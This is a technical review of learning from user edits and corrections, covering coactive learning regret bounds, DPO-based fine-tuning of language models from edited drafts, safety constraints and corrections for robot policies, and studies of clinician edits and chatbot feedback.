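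Previewing works only if the user notices the problem. The simulator shows the scene as the robot represents it, so a child the robot hasn't detected may not appear on the screen. People can also move after the preview but before the robot does. A checkout robot that needs approval for every item would save the cashier little work, so at some point the user has to stop checking.

A hard constraint works without anyone watching. The robot discards every trajectory that brings the blade within, say, 0.5 m of a person, and ranks only the rest by their scores. Corrections can't change this limit, only the weights used in the scores. A user who keeps asking for shorter paths can teach the robot to give clearance less weight, but it will still never plan to pass 0.4 m from a person. If no trajectory satisfies the limit, the robot has to stop or wait.

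Coactive learning is compatible with such a constraint because the regret theorem holds for any set of possible outputs. If that set contains only the permitted trajectories, regret is measured against the best of them. The user's corrections must also respect the limit. If someone moves the knife to 0.3 m by hand, the result is a trajectory that the robot was not allowed to propose. Like other zero-G corrections, this trajectory may already score higher than the proposal, so the robot should skip the update.

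Brunke and colleagues' safety filter also treats its rules as limits. The programs in *OopsieRecover* instead add a penalty for breaking a rule to a penalty for slow progress on the task, then choose the best of the movements that the network generated, even if all of them are bad. This is a reasonable way to keep a mug upright, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow a safety rule when it carries a knife.

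A minimum distance of 0.5 m between a knife and a person would prevent a robot from ever handing someone a knife, so the limit needs exceptions that somebody has to think of in advance. Jain and colleagues raised the same objection to hand-coded preferences, although a few safety limits are easier to write down than everything a household might want. A limit, like a score, also doesn't protect the child on the sofa if the robot has mistaken the child for a cushion.

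## Learning from edits with neural networks

The regret proof for the preference perceptron tracks the growth of a single weight vector, so it requires the score to be a weighted sum of features. A neural network has many layers of weights, and nothing in it corresponds to the hidden weights w* in that proof. In 2024, Tucker and colleagues, a Cornell group that includes Joachims, worked out how much of the guarantee still holds for neural networks and applied the result to language models whose drafts people edit.

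### A bound for any pairwise learner

Their theorem does not specify the learning method. A pairwise learner is any method that takes pairs of outputs, each labelled with the one the user preferred, and returns a score function hₜ(x,y). In each round the system shows the output with the highest score, receives an improved output, and passes the pair to the learner.

The loss on a pair is the utility of the lower-scoring output minus the utility of the higher-scoring one. If a draft with utility 0.55 scores above an edit with utility 0.85, the loss is 0.30. If the edit scores higher, the loss is −0.30. In a tie, the draft counts as the higher-scoring output. With L_T as the total loss over T rounds, the theorem states that

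REG_T ≤ (1/αT) Σₜ ξₜ + L_T/(αT)

The proof takes only a few lines. Rearranging the α-informative condition gives

U(xₜ,yₜ*) − U(xₜ,yₜ) ≤ [U(xₜ,ȳₜ) − U(xₜ,yₜ) + ξₜ]/α

The system showed yₜ because it had the highest score, so ȳₜ can't score higher. The loss on the pair therefore equals the user's improvement, U(xₜ,ȳₜ) − U(xₜ,yₜ). Substituting the loss for the improvement and averaging over the rounds gives the bound.

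For the preference perceptron, the total improvement is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Putting this in place of L_T recovers the original linear bound.

The general theorem guarantees much less than the linear one. Since L_T is just the total improvement, the theorem shows only that regret is small when users find little to improve. In the linear case, their improvements must shrink, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Tucker and colleagues have no such argument for deep networks and don't expect a similar closed-form rate.

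High accuracy on ordinary test data wouldn't fill this gap. A network might rank 95% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, but whenever a user improves a draft, the network has failed to rank the draft below the improved version. The system always shows the output with the highest score, which favours outputs that the network overrates.

Suppose the network's errors are still small, so that its score differences are always within ε of the true differences in utility. The draft scores at least as high as the edit, so the edit's true utility can exceed the draft's by at most ε. The average regret is then at most ε/α plus the slack term. With ε = 0.05, α = 0.6 and no slack, that is about 0.08. Unlike the linear bound, this one doesn't shrink with more rounds unless the network becomes more accurate.

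### From drafts to updates

Tucker and colleagues call their algorithm for language models CoRLL. A language model gives every text y a probability π(y|x) of following the prompt x. In each round, CoRLL takes five steps:

1. It receives a prompt, such as a customer's complaint.
2. It samples k drafts from the current model and shows the user the one with the highest score.
3. The user edits the draft or accepts it.
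4. CoRLL stores the draft and the edited text as a pair, with the edited text as the preferred one.
5. It updates the model by direct preference optimisation, usually once it has 64 new pairs.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate scoring network. The score comes from the model's own probabilities, compared with those of a frozen copy of the original model, π₀:

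s(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

A text has a positive score if training has made it more likely. The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its original behaviour, since training on preferences alone tends to ruin a model's fluency. DPO then assumes that the user prefers ȳ to y with probability

P = σ(s(x,ȳ) − s(x,y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and adjusts the network to make the observed preferences more probable. Before training, every score is zero and P is 0.5.

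This is closely related to the preference perceptron. If the score were w·φ(x,y), a DPO step would change the weights in proportion to

(1 − P) [φ(x,ȳ) − φ(x,y)]

which is the perceptron's update multiplied by 1 − P. The factor is at least one half when the draft scores at least as high as the edit, and close to zero when the edit already scores much higher. DPO thus largely skips the updates that caused trouble for robots whose planner had missed a good trajectory.

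CoRLL can't search all possible texts for the one with the highest score, so an edit may well score higher than the draft. The theorem doesn't cover rounds where this happens, though Tucker and colleagues write that such feedback is merely uninformative. The loss in these rounds is negative, so an edit that raises utility from 0.55 to 0.85 lowers L_T by 0.30, even though the user received a poor draft.

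Sampling more drafts makes this less likely. In a test on film reviews, the model learned clearly better with three drafts per round than with one, and nine added little. The researchers could sample only one draft per round for their larger models, so users saw a random sample instead of the best of several.

### Tests with simulated editors

The experiments used a model with 124 million parameters to write positive film reviews, one with 7 billion to summarise Reddit posts, and one with 13 billion to act as a helpful assistant. All three are small and dated by today's standards.

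The improved texts came from a simulated user, not from people. For each task, the researchers trained an expert model on existing preference data and used its DPO score as the hidden utility. In the main condition with the two larger models, the simulated user drew five texts from the expert and returned the *worst* one that still scored higher than the draft. This feedback is weak, but it is a new text and not really an edit. In another condition, the expert rewrote only the end of the draft. The model being trained improved even when the expert replaced just the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of a summary.

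Tucker and colleagues compared this with a dueling setup, in which the simulated user picks the better of two drafts from the model being trained. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often each trained model's text was better than the original model's.

| Task | Improved text | Improved text, with errors | Choice between two drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Assistant | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

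The advantage on summaries is consistent with the argument that the learner needs to explore less when users supply good outputs. But GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts, so the smaller gap on the assistant task could be due to chance.

In the condition with errors, the simulated user returned the best of the expert's five texts even when all of them were worse than the draft. This happened more often as the models improved. Both models still learned, even though the share of wrong preferences eventually exceeded 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant.

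These error rates are less serious than they sound because the simulated user always chose the least bad text available. Many of the wrong preferences were therefore probably between texts of nearly equal quality, and such errors add little slack. In a further test on film reviews, the researchers deliberately added errors, but they again picked the best text that was worse than the draft. None of these tests include much larger mistakes, such as a tired person deleting the key sentence of a summary.

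The study also lacks a comparison with a simpler learner that just copies the returned texts. Such a learner might have done well, because the texts came from a model that was already good at the task.

### Target, preference or cost

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues point out that a single edit provides three kinds of feedback. The edited text can serve as a target to imitate or as the preferred version in a pair with the original draft, and the amount the user had to change can serve as a cost. Which kind is used affects what a model learns even when a user accepts a draft.

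| Edit used as | Training makes more likely | Effect of an accepted draft |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The edited text | The draft becomes more likely |
| Preference | The edited text relative to the draft | None |
| Cost | Texts that need few changes | The draft counts as perfect |

When a user settles for a good-enough draft, the model therefore learns nothing under the preference approach, while the other two approaches reinforce the draft. The edit-cost approach is also weak because the size of an edit may not match its importance. For example, correcting one digit in a drug dose matters more than rewording a paragraph.

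Misra and colleagues assume in their theory that the user turns any draft into the best possible text with probability at least γ. One pass of editing then multiplies the distance between the model's distribution of texts and the ideal one by at most 1 − γ. If that distance starts at 0.5, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and γ = 0.2, a model that imitates the edits perfectly may still be 0.4 away from the ideal, however many edits it trains on.

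In Misra and colleagues' analysis, preference training has no such floor, but it needs data that cover the comparisons that matter. Cost training does well when a simple function can predict the cost, though they analyse this method without testing it in experiments.

The assumption about γ is stronger in one way than the α-informative condition. A user who always closes half the gap in utility between the text shown and the best text gives 0.5-informative feedback, but γ is zero because the user never returns the best text.

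Imitation can still approach the ideal if users keep editing new drafts. The learner trains on one batch of edits, collects edits to the new model's drafts, and trains on those alone. With γ = 0.2, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then 0.32, and to about 0.05 after ten batches, ignoring errors from limited data. Misra and colleagues prove that average regret falls roughly as 1/√T, though each batch must be larger than the last. Discarding the old edits is essential. MMP-online, the robot learner that treated every correction as optimal, kept them all, so its training examples contradicted each other.

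### When users fix only part of a draft

Misra and colleagues tested target and preference training on summaries and emails. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the drafts, and a larger one simulated the user. The user had hidden preferences that depended on the source of the article, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A strong user edited the draft to satisfy all of them, while a weak user edited for only some, chosen at random.

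The researchers trained models on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had a strong user edit the drafts for 200 new articles. The table gives the average edit distance, which is the number of changes divided by the length of the draft. Lower values are better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
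| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Target and preference together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training a model to imitate complete edits to summaries cut later editing from 0.95 to 0.54. Imitating partial edits hardly helped, because the model learned to write half-corrected summaries and the strong user had to make the remaining corrections. A robot has the same problem if it treats an improved trajectory as the best one.

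The size of this effect is uncertain because the result for partial edits varied widely across three training runs. But with a different model as the test user, the distance rose from 0.49 to 0.77, so the direction of the effect seems reliable.

Preference training did better on emails, and partial edits barely reduced its performance there. It did badly on summaries, and after complete edits it was worse there than no training. The trained models tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off long repetitions before measuring the edit distance, but it was still 1.08.

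The DPO formula allows this kind of failure. It rewards the model for making the edit more likely *relative to the draft*, so both can become less likely. If the edit's probability halves while the draft's falls to a tenth of its value, the score difference still improves, and the lost probability has to go to other texts. In the knife example, going beyond the user's correction led the robot to a better trajectory, but a language model has far more outputs to choose from, many of them nonsense.

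Adding the two training objectives together reduces this problem, because the target objective keeps the edited text likely. The combined method gave by far the best summaries, but for emails with partial edits it was no better than no training.

The switching method trains the models separately and uses each user's edits to choose which one writes the next draft. It usually picks the model whose drafts have needed the fewest changes so far, but occasionally tries the others. In its worst setting, it was 0.16 behind the best method. The combined objective had the same worst gap, compared with 0.58 for target training and 0.87 for preference training. Either combination is therefore safer than target or preference training alone when nobody knows how thoroughly users edit.

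### Corrections to neural robot policies

Robot researchers face the same choice when a person takes over from a neural network that controls an arm. In *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared plain imitation of the corrections with five other methods in four simulated tasks, where a program provided the corrections. Imitation succeeded 88% of the time. Adding a DPO objective to imitation lowered this to 69%. Li and colleagues suggest that comparing two short sequences of movements leaves nearly all others unconstrained.

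Their own method, which reached 92%, treats a correction as evidence for a range of acceptable movements. The range is centred on the person's movement, and its width depends on how far the robot's movement was from the person's. If the robot would have passed a vase at 0.1 m and the person moved the arm to 0.5 m, a radius of half the difference gives an acceptable range of 0.3 to 0.7 m. The network learns to stay within the range and can do so with movements close to those it already produces.

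This helps most when corrections are imprecise. With random errors added to the teacher's movements, imitation fell to 71%, while the new method still reached 87%. In a test with a real robot arm and a human teacher, the arm had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. It solved the hard version in 35 of 40 attempts with the new method, compared with 23 with imitation.

Learning from preferences can also work on robots if something else limits what the network does with them. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate scoring network on corrections from four tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector. Each preference pair consisted of ten steps of a person's movement and the ten steps the robot would have produced from the same starting point. The score then steered a frozen vision-language-action model.

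The steered robot succeeded in 181 of 200 trials, compared with 138 for the original model and 169 for a model retrained to imitate the corrections. The lead over imitation is small enough that it could be due to chance. The scoring network gave no improvement when trained on preferences alone. It also needed a penalty for steering too hard and examples of good movements that it should not change.

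In a further test, the robot sampled five movements and carried out the one with the highest score, succeeding in 92% of trials. The Cornell robots chose among their planner's trajectories in nearly the same way, but computed the score with a weighted sum instead of a neural network. But Tang and colleagues trained the score once on a fixed set of corrections, and they give no guarantee that it will improve performance on longer tasks.

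*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) instead labels as undesirable the robot's last few actions before a person takes over. This avoids having to guess what the robot would have done next, but it may mislabel actions that were fine.

### Edits and feedback from real people

The users in both text studies were language models, but people who edit real documents often know things the system doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 medical notes that clinicians had edited after a commercial product drafted them from recorded conversations. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the product's input doesn't support. For example, a doctor may have added a recent lab result or something the patient said while not being recorded.

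An edit that adds a lab result missing from the context x makes the note better, so it can be good coactive feedback. But the model can't learn what the lab result is when x doesn't include it. It can only learn that notes with lab results are better, and may then invent them. The robot that had no feature for a sleeping child was likewise missing information it needed. More training can't remove the regret, because the best note depends on facts outside x.

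Jeong and colleagues couldn't publish the real edits, so they tested the effect on hospital summaries, with GPT-5.5 rewriting drafts to match what clinicians had written. Three models trained to imitate all these edits included more of what a clinician would, but made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers undid the unsupported changes before training, the models kept much of the benefit and mostly stayed as accurate as before.

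They used the edits only as targets, but preference training would probably not avoid the problem either, since the added lab result is what distinguishes the edit from the draft. The filter suits coactive learning well, because a note with some of the doctor's changes undone will usually still be better than the draft, even if it is no longer the best possible note. The filter also makes mistakes. For one of the models, its decisions matched the clinicians' judgments on only 78% of the edits they checked.

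Many people tell a chatbot that something is wrong with its answer instead of editing it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that learning from the content of such replies helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this is partly due to the evaluation. They asked models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model did so in 53% and 26%.

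A language model judged whether each problem was fixed. Its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human annotators on the real conversations, but agreed well on answers with deliberately inserted errors, so the evidence from those answers is firmer. The large model fixed 96% of the inserted errors with feedback and 86% without.

The researchers then had another language model judge which revision was better, without showing it the feedback. They looked only at inserted errors that the large model had fixed with feedback but not without it. The judge preferred the corrected answer in just 55% of these cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge was biased towards changes in style, and that models are worse at judging corrections they couldn't have made themselves.

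They trained no models, so their results don't show that learning from such feedback works. But the results cast doubt on evaluations like that of Tucker and colleagues, where GPT-4 chose the winner. A model trained on people's edits might improve in ways that such a judge misses. Measuring how much the same people still edit the model's drafts would avoid the need for a judge, and companies with writing tools already collect that data.
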